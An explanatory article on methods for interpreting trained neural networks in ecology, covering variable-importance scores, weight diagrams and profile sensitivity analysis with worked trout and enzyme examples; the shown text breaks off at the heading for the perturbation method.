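# Interpreting trained neural networks in ecology: variable importance, sensitivity analysis, weight diagrams and randomisation tests

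## Neural networks in ecology and the black-box complaint

An artificial neural network is a statistical model that converts input values into a prediction through layers of simple connected units. In the mid-1990s ecologists began to fit small networks to field data, for example to predict the density of trout in a stream from the depth, current and altitude of each site. The networks often predicted better than regression did. But a fitted network consists of dozens of numbers with no obvious biological meaning, and ecologists soon called the models black boxes. In response, they developed methods for finding out how a trained network depends on its inputs. Some methods score each input using the numbers inside the network, and some change the inputs and record how the prediction changes. Others draw the network as a diagram, or compare it with networks trained on shuffled data.

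### How a multilayer perceptron works

The type that ecologists have used most is the multilayer perceptron. It passes the inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to an output, and ecological models usually have just one such layer. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a curved function to it. With $n$ inputs and $H$ hidden units, the output is

$$\hat{y} = g\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_j\, f\Big(a_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{ij}\,x_i\Big)\Big), \qquad f(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

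Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, such as altitude, $v_{ij}$ is the connection weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to the output. The constants $a_j$ and $b$ are biases, which shift the totals up or down. In *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction*, Lek and Guegan (1999) treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The function $f$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any total $s$ to a value between 0 and 1. The output function $g$ may be the same curve or may leave the total unchanged. The prediction is $\hat{y}$.

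The curve makes the network different from a regression. As a hidden unit's total goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0.50 to 0.88; from 2 to 4 it rises only to 0.98. So the same difference in altitude can change the prediction a good deal at one site and hardly at all at another, depending on what the other inputs have already added to the total. This lets a network represent an interaction (an effect of one variable that depends on the value of another) without an explicit interaction term. For the same reason, a single weight can't be interpreted like a regression coefficient.

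Training sets the weights by repeated correction. The computer starts from small random weights, calculates $\hat{y}$ for a site, and compares it with the observed value $y$. It then changes every weight by $\eta \times \delta \times$ (the signal that entered the connection), where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small step size, and $\delta$ is the error term of the unit the connection leads to. For the output unit, $\delta = (y-\hat{y})\,g'$, the prediction error times the slope of the output function. For hidden unit $j$, it is $\delta_j = f'\,w_j\,\delta$, so the error passed back to each hidden unit is proportional to its weight on the output. The computer repeats this procedure, called backpropagation, over all the sites many times, often hundreds, and the squared error falls.

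A network trained for too long begins to fit peculiarities of the training sites. Error on those sites keeps falling, while error on other sites falls at first and then rises. Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan, in their review *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* (preprint 2005, published 2006), judged this overtraining the major problem in the ecological literature. They prefer early stopping, in which part of the training data is held back and training stops when the error on that part starts to rise. They object to using the test data for this purpose because it leaves no independent test. However, Park and Lek, in their textbook chapter *Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), advise stopping where the error on the test set is lowest.

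### Why ecologists took it up

Ecological relationships are seldom linear. Many species do best at intermediate temperatures, and the effect of a strong current may depend on how much shelter the stream offers. Regression can model these patterns only if the analyst specifies the right curves and interactions beforehand. A multilayer perceptron needs no assumed form, and with enough hidden units it can approximate any continuous function. Özesmi and colleagues list these among the advantages that ecologists reported, along with not having to assume how the data are distributed.

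The early results looked impressive. Lek et al. (1996), in *Application of Neural Networks to Modeling Nonlinear Relationships in Ecology*, related the density of brown trout spawning sites to habitat characteristics. Multiple regression reached an $R^2$ (the share of the variation the model accounts for) of 0.47 on the raw variables and 0.72 after nonlinear transformation, while the neural network reached 0.96.

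A second trout study from the same year often comes up in the literature on interpretation. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) divided 51 sites on 13 rivers in the French Pyrenees into 232 stretches of uniform habitat and sampled about 12,000 trout. Their network had eight inputs, including altitude, depth, two measures of current and shelter, and eight hidden units. They chose this configuration because it fitted best, with an $R^2$ of 0.879. It has 64 weights into the hidden layer and 8 out of it, or 72 excluding biases. Özesmi and colleagues cite a textbook rule of thumb of about ten training observations per weight, which would have required 720 stretches of river. The study had only 232, so the $R^2$ of 0.879 may overstate how well the network performs.

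In the 1990s, ecologists also used neural networks to study fish species richness in rivers. Park and Lek's worked example does this with 191 sites in the Adour–Garonne river network. Their neural network is far smaller, with four inputs (altitude, distance from the source, and the percentages of urban and forested land) and three hidden units. Its $R^2$ fell modestly, from 0.70 on the 111 training sites to 0.62 on the 80 test sites.

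By December 1998 there was enough work of this kind for a workshop in Toulouse, which drew about 100 participants from 24 countries. Lek and Guegan, introducing its papers, reported that networks had outperformed classical methods in most earlier applications. Özesmi and colleagues found the same tendency, although linear methods did just as well in some studies.

### The complaint

The black-box charge came from the method's own advocates. Lek and Guegan define a neural network as a "black box" approach with great capacity for prediction. In the Pyrenean study, Lek and colleagues concede that a network does not in principle make clear what each explanatory variable contributes, and they give this as their reason for examining the network. Anyone with the fitted model can print all 72 weights, but this explains very little because the weights act jointly and nonlinearly.

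A black-box model can be good enough for forecasting. Someone who has to predict next week's algal bloom needs the prediction to be right, and can check it a week later. But an ecologist usually fits a model to learn what limits a population, and a river manager wants to know whether adding shelter would bring more trout. Neither can learn this from a good $R^2$. The model may also fail in other rivers, because it can predict well in the surveyed ones by using a relation that holds only there. Without some knowledge of the relations it uses, nobody can tell in advance where it will fail.

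The black-box complaint began with small networks and has persisted beyond them. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) raises it again for the deep networks that now identify animals in photographs, and cautions that explaining a model after the fact does not make the model itself interpretable.

### Three meanings of importance

Asking which variables are "important" can mean at least three different things, and the ecological papers often shift between them. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these meanings exactly by defining what it would mean for an input to have no importance.

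- *What does the fitted model use?* Input $j$ is irrelevant in this sense if the prediction never changes when $x_j$ alone changes. This is a fact about the fitted formula, whatever the world is like.
- *What improves prediction?* Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected error that any model of a given family can reach with all the inputs, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can reach without input $j$. The input is irrelevant if $R^*_{-j} = R^*$.
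- *What drives the ecosystem?* Input $j$ is irrelevant if setting it to a different value by intervention would leave the distribution of the outcome as it was. In symbols, $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$ is the same for every $x$, where "do" marks an intervention as opposed to an observation.

Altitude in the Pyrenean study shows that these questions can have very different answers. Lek and colleagues found that the predicted density of trout was very sensitive to altitude, which answers the first question. To answer the second, they retrained the network without each input in turn. $R^2$ fell every time, so they concluded that all eight variables play a role. That inference is weak if $R^2$ measures fit to the training sites, as it seems to here, because a flexible model will usually fit a little worse with one input fewer, even if that input was noise. On the third question, they treated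 altitude as a stand-in for climate, slope, streambed and water quality, rather than as something trout respond to directly. They also suggested that gorges blocking the passage of fish could explain a sharp drop in density above 1,000 metres. If that is right, a fish pass would change the number of trout at a given altitude.

The first two questions can also have completely different answers. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a small constructed example. The outcome $Y$ and an input $X_1$ are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second input $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. A model predicts $X_1 - X_2$, which is always zero, so its mean squared error is 1. If the values of $X_1$ are shuffled and those of $X_2$ are not, the inputs no longer cancel, and the error rises to $1+1+1=3$. Permutation importance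 is this rise in error after shuffling, so $X_1$ scores 2, although it carries no information about $Y$ and a model without it would predict just as well.

Inputs often overlap in field data. The Pyrenean network has eight inputs, including depth and the Froude number, a measure of flow calculated as velocity divided by the square root of the product of depth and gravitational acceleration. Lek and colleagues report that the Froude number influences predicted density and that depth alone has no notable effect. They may be right, since an earlier conventional analysis also found no relation with depth. But some of the effect of depth could reach the prediction through the Froude number, and a low score for depth cannot rule that out.

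Raskutti and colleagues prove that the three questions have the same answers under certain demanding conditions. The inputs that the true response function depends on are the same as those that carry extra information about the outcome if the inputs determine the outcome without noise and no input is redundant. Inputs that carry extra information are the same as those that improve prediction if the family of models is rich enough and the measure of error reflects the whole distribution of the outcome. Squared error, the usual choice in ecology, reflects only the mean. Association coincides with causation when an experimenter assigns the values of the input at random. A river survey doesn't meet the first and last sets of conditions, because its data are noisy, its inputs overlap, and no one assigns inputs such as altitude.

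Which question to ask depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this about Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a prediction among its inputs, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They compare two versions of the technique on a credit-risk model and on a problem of biological discovery, and each version does better on one of them. An ecologist's problem is generally closer to biological discovery.

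### Opening the box, and checking whether there is anything in it

Özesmi and colleagues hold that nobody should treat a multilayer perceptron as a black box, and they name five kinds of technique for making it more transparent:

- sensitivity analysis, which varies one input while the others stay fixed;
- input variable relevances, which score each input by its squared weights;
- neural interpretation diagrams, which draw the weights as lines of varying thickness;
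- randomisation tests, which compare the weights with those of networks trained on a shuffled response;
- partial derivatives, the slopes of the output with respect to each input.

All five methods start from a trained network, so they primarily describe what that network uses to make its predictions. Özesmi and colleagues recommend them as a means to ecological understanding, but moving from a description of the network to conclusions about the ecology requires separate evidence. At a minimum, the network must predict well outside its training data. One of their own models looked passable in training but did no better than chance on an independent data set.

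Before any of this they advise a simpler check, which is to fit a network with no hidden layer. Its formula is $\hat{y} = g(b + \sum_i v_i x_i)$, an ordinary linear model, or a logistic one if $g$ is the S-shaped curve. If it predicts as well as the full network, they argue, there are no interactions or nonlinear terms worth modelling, and the ecologist can use the linear model and read its coefficients directly. The next candidate is a "transformation-only" network, in which each input feeds a single hidden unit of its own:

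$$\hat{y} = g\Big(b + \sum_{i} w_i\, f(a_i + v_i x_i)\Big)$$

This version can fit a nonlinear effect for each input but cannot combine inputs within a hidden unit. If it predicts as well as the full network, the analyst can transform the variables and go back to a linear model. Looking for interactions inside the full network is justified only when it outperforms both this version and the linear model.

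The advice is sound and easy to follow, but the second comparison does not isolate interactions. A single S-shaped curve can only rise or only fall, so it cannot fit the hump-shaped responses that are common in ecology. In the Pyrenean network, for example, predicted trout density peaks between 600 and 1,000 metres. A full network could therefore outperform the transformation-only version by fitting one such response, even if no variables interact. The first comparison can also miss a real interaction when there are few sites, because the data may be too sparse for the network to outperform a linear model.

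The figures for the trout spawning sites can be read in the same way. The rise from 0.47 to 0.72 came from transforming the variables, so it reflects curvature. The rise from 0.72 to 0.96 might reflect interactions, but it might equally come from better-shaped curves or overtraining. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the network on sites it had not been trained on.

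## Scores and diagrams made from the connection weights

The most direct way to interpret a trained network uses only its fitted connection weights and some arithmetic. Özesmi and colleagues list two techniques of this kind, input variable relevances and neural interpretation diagrams. Ecologists also use two other scores, Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight score. Garson's algorithm was the most common method in the ecological literature when Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared the available methods in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. They recommended the connection-weight score instead. These methods often give conflicting results, and a network with three inputs and two hidden units is enough to show why.

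### An example network

The example has inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and hidden units A and B. The hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one in the earlier formula, except that it runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when the total is 0. There are no biases, and the output simply adds the two hidden signals:

$$\hat{y} = \tanh(3x_1 + x_2) + \tanh(-3x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

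| | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from $x_1$ | 3 | −3 |
| Weight from $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from $x_3$ | 0 | −1 |
| Weight to the output | 1 | 1 |

Several of the methods use path weights. A path weight is the product of an input-to-hidden weight and the hidden-to-output weight that follows it, $v_{ij}w_j$ in the earlier notation. Both output weights here are 1, so for now each path weight equals its input-to-hidden weight. All three inputs have a standard deviation of 1.

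### Input variable relevance

Özesmi and colleagues credit relevance and the diagram to a 1999 study by two of them, Özesmi and Özesmi, who modelled the nesting of interacting marsh birds. The relevance of an input is the sum of the squared weights leaving it, divided by the same sum for all inputs:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j v_{ij}^2}{\sum_k \sum_j v_{kj}^2}$$

In the example, the squared weights sum to $3^2 + (-3)^2 = 18$ for $x_1$, $1 + 1 = 2$ for $x_2$ and $0 + 1 = 1$ for $x_3$. The total is 21, so the relevances are 86, 10 and 5 per cent (101 in total because of rounding). Squaring increases the influence of large weights. The weights of $x_1$ are three times those of $x_2$ in magnitude, but its relevance is nine times as high.

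The formula leaves out the weights to the output. For example, $x_3$ can affect the prediction only through B. If the connection from B to the output were removed, $x_3$ would have no effect on the prediction, but its relevance would still be 5 per cent.

### Garson's algorithm

G. D. Garson published a different score in the magazine *AI Expert* in April 1991. It divides each hidden unit among the inputs and then adds up what each input has received. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out the steps, which use absolute values throughout:

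1. For each input and hidden unit, multiply the weight into the unit by the weight from the unit to the output.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each product by the sum of the products for all inputs. This gives every input a share of that unit.
3. Add each input's shares over all the hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the scores add up to 100 per cent.

At hidden unit A the products are 3, 1 and 0, so the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At B the products are 3, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The sums over both units are 1.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Garson's algorithm divides these by their total, 2, which gives 67.5 per cent to $x_1$, 22.5 to $x_2$ and 10 to $x_3$. The order is the same as for relevance, but the gaps are smaller because nothing is squared.

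The usual objection to Garson's algorithm is that it ignores the signs of the weights. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the algorithm adds the sizes of the two effects. Kingston and colleagues argue that the effects should offset each other and the input should count for less.

Kingston and colleagues also reverse the procedure to score the hidden units. For each input, they calculate each hidden unit's share of the products, then add up each unit's shares across the inputs. In the example, A and B split $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally, while all of $x_3$ goes to B, so A scores 33 per cent and B 67 per cent. These scores can help an analyst decide which hidden units to remove.

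### The connection-weight score

Keeping the signs gives the connection-weight score, also called Olden's method. It is the sum of an input's path weights over all hidden units:

$$C_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\,w_j$$

For $x_1$ this is $3 - 3 = 0$, for $x_2$ it is $1 + 1 = 2$, and for $x_3$ it is $0 - 1 = -1$. So $x_1$ has a score of zero here, although it ranked first by a wide margin under the other two scores.

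Olden and Jackson introduced the sum to ecologists in 2002 as part of a randomisation test, and Olden, Joy and Death later gave the name Connection Weight Approach to using the sum as a score. The idea had already appeared outside ecology. Mak and Blanning's 1998 paper on business decisions, *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, describes a measure by Yoon and colleagues that divides the same signed sum by a total over all inputs.

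The score has a clear meaning in one special case. If the hidden units were straight lines instead of curves, with $f(s) = s$, the whole network would collapse into

$$\hat{y} = \text{constant} + \sum_i \Big(\sum_j v_{ij}\,w_j\Big)\,x_i$$

and each connection-weight score would be an ordinary regression coefficient. A real hidden unit is close to a straight line only while its total stays near zero. The larger the totals become, the less the score resembles a coefficient.

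The result is a signed number with no upper limit, unlike the percentages of the other two methods. *Variable importance using connection weights*, a help page for the R package NeuralNetTools, advises comparing scores only between inputs of the same model. It also notes that the method works with several hidden layers, where the weights are multiplied along longer paths. Garson's algorithm works only with one hidden layer.

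### Why the rankings disagree

Relevance and Garson's algorithm measure how strongly an input is connected to the hidden units. The connection-weight score measures the input's net effect on the output, so positive and negative paths can cancel. The difference is as large as it can be for $x_1$, which has two strong paths of opposite sign.

Neither the high scores nor the zero describes $x_1$ fully. When $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, the two hidden signals are $\tanh(3x_1)$ and $\tanh(-3x_1)$, which cancel, so changing $x_1$ has no effect. When $x_2$ is 1 and $x_3$ is still 0, the prediction falls from 1.52 at $x_1 = 0$ to 0.04 at $x_1 = 1$, so raising $x_1$ nearly removes the effect of $x_2$. The path weights of $x_1$ sum to zero because it has no overall direction, but the network uses it heavily through its interaction with $x_2$.

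There is reason to be careful with the objection to Garson's algorithm, because opposite paths offset each other only if the two hidden units respond equally steeply to a change in their totals. If hidden unit A is on the flat part of its curve and hidden unit B is on the steep part, the path through B has the larger effect. A connection-weight score near zero may therefore come from an input whose paths are all weak, or from one with strong opposing paths. The analyst has to look at the separate path weights to tell which.

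Mak and Blanning made the general point that neither Yoon's measure nor Garson's includes the slope of the hidden units. Their remedy was to multiply each path weight by the average slope of its hidden unit over the training data, before summing:

$$M_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\,\bar{f}'_j\,w_j$$

They then divided each input's score by the sum of the absolute scores for all inputs. Multiplying by the average slope reduces the influence of hidden units that stay on the flat part of their curve, but it would do little for $x_1$. Averaging discards the differences between data points that made $x_1$ matter, so if A and B have similar average slopes, 3 times A's slope minus 3 times B's is still close to zero.

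Mak and Blanning's own application contains a similar conflict. They trained a network on the judgments of 36 senior business students about whether a firm should launch a new product, with seven yes-or-no inputs and three hidden units. All three measures ranked the firm's position in its industry first. The two signed measures ranked the cost of market development second, while Garson's algorithm ranked financial strength second. Mak and Blanning suggest that the signed measures agree because they normalise in the same way. Opposing paths probably contribute too, since they report that financial strength counts against a launch at one hidden unit and in favour of it at another, and only the signed measures offset these effects.

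### Two formulas called Garson's algorithm

A further disagreement arises within Garson's algorithm itself. In the steps above, the first multiplies every weight into a hidden unit by the same output weight, and the second divides by a sum that contains the same factor. The output weight therefore cancels:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{|v_{ij}|\,|w_j|}{\sum_k |v_{kj}|\,|w_j|} = \frac{|v_{ij}|}{\sum_k |v_{kj}|}, \qquad G_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_j q_{ij}$$

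Here $q_{ij}$ is the share of hidden unit $j$ that goes to input $i$, and $H$ is the number of hidden units. Every hidden unit counts equally, even one with almost no connection to the output. The other formula works out the shares first and multiplies by the output weight afterwards, so that the weight stays:

$$G'_i = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,q_{ij}}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

The two give the same result in the example because both output weights are 1. Their results differ if the weight from A to the output is 5 instead.

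| Score for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Both output weights 1 | A's output weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (%) | 86, 10, 5 | 86, 10, 5 |
| Garson, output weight cancels (%) | 67.5, 22.5, 10 | 67.5, 22.5, 10 |
| Garson, output weight stays (%) | 67.5, 22.5, 10 | 72.5, 24.2, 3.3 |
| Connection-weight score | 0, 2, −1 | 12, 6, −1 |

The new network gives different predictions because A now counts five times as much. The scores from relevance and the cancelling formula are unchanged. Under the formula that keeps the weight, the score for $x_3$, which reaches the output only through B, drops from 10 to 3.3 per cent. The connection-weight score changes most, because the paths of $x_1$ no longer balance.

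Both formulas are in use. The code in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the output weight and then divides within each hidden unit, so the weight cancels. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, give a "Garson equation" in which it does not cancel. Their network had two outputs, the glucose and the phenolic compounds released from maize stalks, and they wanted to know which processing conditions mattered for each. They could not have learned this from the formula in which the weight cancels, because it gives each input the same importance for both outputs.

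Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, published all the weights of a network that shows how much the choice can matter. The network has six hidden units and predicts how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye from water, using the ratio of the two enzymes and the concentrations of the dye and the product. The table gives their three sets of scores, with relevances calculated from the same weights.

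| Score | Enzyme ratio | Dye | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (%) | 3 | 81 | 16 |
| Garson, output weight cancels (%) | 21 | 52 | 27 |
| Garson, output weight stays (%) | 55 | 38 | 7 |
| Connection-weight score | 28.0 | 10.2 | −3.6 |

The enzyme ratio comes last on the first two rows and first on the other two because of one hidden unit, in which it has the largest share. That unit's output weight is 12.8, and the other five have output weights between 0.06 and 0.70 in size, so the unit supplies 90 per cent of the total when the output weights are included. When they are left out, that unit is just one of six, and the dye has the largest share of three of the others.

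Ding and colleagues prefer the last two rows and report the enzyme ratio as the most influential factor. They are right that a score should include the output weights, but none of the four scores uses the dominant hidden unit's bias of 5.0. With the inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, that unit's total input ranges from about 1.2 to 8.8, and an S-shaped curve is nearly flat over most of that range. So near the middle of the data, the ratio changes the prediction far less than its path weight of 29 suggests. The agreement between the last two rows is weak support for the ranking because both rely on the same large output weight.

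The equation printed in their paper for the connection-weight score has absolute value bars, which would make a negative score impossible, yet the product has a score of −3.6. The published weights reproduce the reported scores only without the bars. In the three-input network, copying the formula as printed would change the scores from 0, 2 and −1 to 6, 2 and 1.

Later authors disagree about which formula was Garson's. Ding and colleagues call the cancelling formula the original and the other a modification. Mak and Blanning, writing only seven years after Garson, attribute the formula that keeps the weight to the 1991 article. They add that Garson's measure gives more influence than Yoon's does to the weights between the hidden units and the output. This remark would be odd if those weights cancelled, so a misprint is unlikely. On this evidence, Garson most likely printed the version that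 keeps the weight, since Mak and Blanning's account is earlier and consistent.

The cancelling version may have come from Goh. *Back-propagation neural networks for modeling complex systems* (Goh, 1995) cites Garson's article, and the NeuralNetTools documentation describes the algorithm as Garson's "modified by Goh 1995" and refers readers to Goh's appendix for the details. The package cannot be the origin of the cancelling steps, since Kingston and colleagues had set them out years before it existed. This evidence is indirect and does not show whether Goh meant to change the method or only to explain it. A paper that reports "Garson's algorithm" without a formula has therefore not specified its method, and two such papers may not be comparable.

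### The units of the inputs

All of these scores also depend on the scale of the inputs. Suppose an analyst records $x_3$ in a unit ten times larger, so that its values become ten times smaller. For the example network to make the same predictions, its weight from $x_3$ to B must change from −1 to −10. Nothing else about the model changes, but the relevance of $x_3$ rises from 5 to 83 per cent, its share under Garson's algorithm rises from 10 to 36 per cent, and its connection-weight score goes from −1 to −10.

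Özesmi and colleagues standardise their inputs to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, mainly because their networks then perform better. This also makes the weights roughly comparable, because one unit of any input is now a typical difference between sites. Ding and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues, instead rescale each input to run from −1 to 1, which can give different scores. If one site is far deeper than the rest, this rescaling squeezes the other sites' depths into a narrow band, and the network needs a larger weight to tell them apart. *Normalization Influence* criticises weight-based methods, including Garson's and Yoon's, for ignoring these scaling factors, and proposes a score that includes them.

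### Reading a neural interpretation diagram

A neural interpretation diagram shows the whole network, with circles for the inputs, hidden units and output, and a line for each connection weight. The thickness of each line is proportional to the size of the weight. Black lines show positive weights and grey lines show negative weights, which is also the default in Beck (2024), *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*.

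In a diagram of the example network, $x_1$ has a thick black line to A and an equally thick grey line to B. Thin black lines run from $x_2$ to both hidden units, and a thin grey line runs from $x_3$ to B. Thin black lines also connect A and B to the output.

The reader finds the direction of an effect by following a path from an input to the output and comparing the colours of its two lines. Kingston and colleagues explain that two weights with the same sign give a positive effect and two with opposite signs give a negative one, so two grey lines in a row mean a positive effect. Both paths from $x_2$ are positive, the only path from $x_3$ is negative, and $x_1$ has one positive path and one negative path.

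An S-shaped curve always rises, so if all the paths from an input are positive, increasing that input always increases the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs. This is true of $x_2$ here. Increasing $x_3$ always lowers the prediction, because all its paths are negative. For an input with mixed paths, like $x_1$, the diagram does not show whether the prediction will rise or fall, because that depends on how steep each hidden unit's curve is at a given site.

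Line thickness is easier to misread. Özesmi and colleagues suggest looking at the lines that leave the inputs to see which variables matter most. This amounts to estimating relevance by eye and has the same weakness. In the enzyme network, the thickest line by far runs from the dye to the second hidden unit, with a weight of −32.2. That unit's weight to the output is only 0.15, so the path weight is −4.8. The much thinner line from the enzyme ratio to the dominant hidden unit has a weight of 2.3, but its path weight is 29.2. The reader has to multiply the weights along each path, which is hard to do by comparing line widths.

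Diagrams can also suggest interactions, since inputs can combine only where their lines meet at a hidden unit. Kingston and colleagues propose that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. At B this rule identifies $x_1$ with $x_2$, and $x_2$ with $x_3$. But it misses interactions between inputs whose weights have the same sign. At A both weights are positive, 3 and 1, yet $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact strongly. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 increases A's signal by 0.76 when $x_1$ is 0, but by only 0.004 when $x_1$ is 1, because A is already near its maximum. Conversely, weights of opposite sign produce hardly any interaction if they are so small that the hidden unit stays on the straight part of its curve.

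A safer reading is that any two inputs with sizeable weights into the same hidden unit may interact. Two inputs that share no hidden unit cannot interact if the output is a plain sum, but trained networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, so a diagram rarely rules out an interaction.

### The same network in different colours

The colour of a single line means very little on its own. The tanh curve is symmetrical about zero, so $\tanh(-s) = -\tanh(s)$. It follows that

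$$w\,\tanh\Big(\sum_i v_i x_i\Big) = (-w)\,\tanh\Big(\sum_i (-v_i)\,x_i\Big)$$

Reversing the sign of every weight into a hidden unit, and of the weight out of it, therefore leaves its contribution to the output exactly as it was. If the unit has a bias, that changes sign as well. Applied to B in the example, this turns the incoming weights of −3, 1 and −1 into 3, −1 and 1, and the output weight into −1:

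$$\hat{y} = \tanh(3x_1 + x_2) - \tanh(3x_1 - x_2 + x_3)$$

This is the same function, so the prediction for each site is unchanged, but all four lines at B have changed colour. Two thick black lines now leave $x_1$, and someone who looked only at that side of the diagram would conclude that $x_1$ has a consistently positive effect. One black and one grey line now leave $x_2$, although its effect is always positive.

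The path weights have not changed, because each is a product of two numbers that both changed sign. For example, the path weight from $x_1$ through B is now $3 \times (-1)$, which is still $-3$. The connection-weight score, relevance and both versions of Garson's algorithm therefore stay the same. Kingston and colleagues' rule for interactions also gives the same result, because weights that had opposite signs at B still do.

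A network with eight tanh hidden units has $2^8 = 256$ such versions, all making identical predictions, and which one training produces depends on the random starting weights. The same is true of logistic hidden units, except that reversing the signs around a unit with output weight $w$ also requires adding $w$ to the output bias, because $f(-s) = 1 - f(s)$. Conflicting colours in two diagrams are therefore not evidence that the networks' predictions differ. Colouring each whole path by its path weight would avoid the problem but require more lines.

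### When a diagram has too many lines

The diagram of a network with $n$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and one output has $nH + H$ lines. The example has eight, one with zero thickness. The enzyme network has 24, and the Pyrenean trout network would have 72. A network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units would have 210.

Özesmi and colleagues say diagrams with 20 or more variables are too complicated to give any insight. They note that people who analyse cognitive maps, which are drawings of how someone thinks causes and effects are connected, typically work with about twelve variables. Removing the lines that fail a significance test helps to some extent. Marcus Beck, who wrote NeuralNetTools and its function for drawing the diagrams, called them "quite useless for anything but the simplest models" in *Variable importance in neural networks*, a 2013 post on the blog R is my friend. Beck found them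 especially hard to follow when the sign changes after the hidden layer. The network in that post had eight inputs and eight hidden units, the same size as the trout network.

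## Sensitivity analysis: varying the inputs and computing slopes

Most weight-based scores do not depend on where the data lie on the hidden units' curves. Sensitivity analysis avoids this problem by running the network with a changed input and seeing how the prediction responds. Ecologists have mainly done this by moving one input across its whole range (the profile method), adding random noise to it (the perturbation method), or calculating the effect of a very small change at each site (the partial derivative method).

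### The profile method

The profile method comes from the two trout studies of 1996. In the Pyrenean one, Lek and colleagues entered "fictitious configurations" of the eight inputs into the trained network and compared its responses with their field observations. The procedure has since become fairly standard:

1. Choose one input and divide its range, from the lowest to the highest value in the data, into equal steps.
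2. Set all the other inputs to their minimum and calculate the prediction at every step.
3. Repeat with the other inputs at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum.
4. Plot the predictions against the chosen input, with one curve for each level of the others.
5. Do the same for each of the remaining inputs.

Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues (2018) used these five levels and 50 steps in *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* to study where a small freshwater fish occurs in north-eastern Italy. The `lekprofile` function in the R package NeuralNetTools has slightly different defaults. According to RDocumentation, it calculates 100 values along the range and uses six levels (the minimum, the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and the maximum).

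The shape of a curve shows whether the predicted response is straight, curved, single-peaked or flat, and its height from lowest to highest point roughly indicates how much the input matters. R-bloggers' *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks* recommends checking whether the form of the response changes with the values of the other inputs, since such a change suggests an interaction. If an input has the same effect at all values of the other inputs, its curves are parallel.

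The three-input network from the previous section has curves that are far from parallel. Its formula is

$$\hat{y} = \tanh(3x_1 + x_2) + \tanh(-3x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

The table gives the predictions as $x_1$ goes from −1 to 1, with $x_3$ fixed at 0 and $x_2$ at three levels.

| | $x_1=-1$ | $x_1=-0.5$ | $x_1=0$ | $x_1=0.5$ | $x_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=1$ | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
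| $x_2=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2=-1$ | −0.04 | −0.52 | −1.52 | −0.52 | −0.04 |

The curve is a hump when $x_2$ is 1, flat when it is 0 and a trough when it is −1. Plotting all three curves shows that $x_1$ matters and that its effect depends on $x_2$, neither of which is apparent from the connection-weight score of zero. Averaging the curves would obscure this, because their average is zero everywhere.

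The table keeps $x_3$ at 0, whereas the standard method moves all the other inputs to the same level together, so $x_3$ would also be 1 when $x_2$ is 1. The prediction at $x_1=0$ would then be only 0.76, half as high. The curves would still have different shapes, but the analyst would have to vary the other inputs separately to find out whether $x_2$ or $x_3$ was responsible.

The output function can also keep curves from being parallel. If the network predicts the probability that a species is present, an S-shaped output function flattens every curve as it approaches 0 or 1, so two inputs that simply add up inside the function will appear to interact. Plotting the total before applying the output function removes this effect.

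### Holding the other inputs at cluster centres

Setting every other input to its minimum, and then every one to its maximum, can produce combinations of values that no real river has. Marcus Beck's 2018 version of the method, an option in the same R function, instead groups similar sites by k-means clustering, which divides them into a chosen number of groups so that each site is close to the average of its own group. It then holds the other inputs at these averages, called cluster centres, while one input varies.

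In a river survey, one centre might describe a cold, steep mountain stream and another a warm lowland river. Each profile curve then corresponds to a recognisable type of site, which is easier to interpret than a curve with the other inputs all held at their 20th percentiles. According to RDocumentation, the function can also draw a bar chart of the values at each centre, and users can enter their own values. They can then hold the other inputs at the conditions of a real site, or change just one of them at a time.

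Even with clusters, the function varies the chosen input from its overall minimum to its overall maximum, so the mountain stream's curve may extend to temperatures that occur only in the lowlands. The curves also depend on the number of clusters, which the analyst has to choose. Since the cluster centres usually differ in several inputs, comparing two curves does not show which input causes the difference between them.

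### The perturbation method

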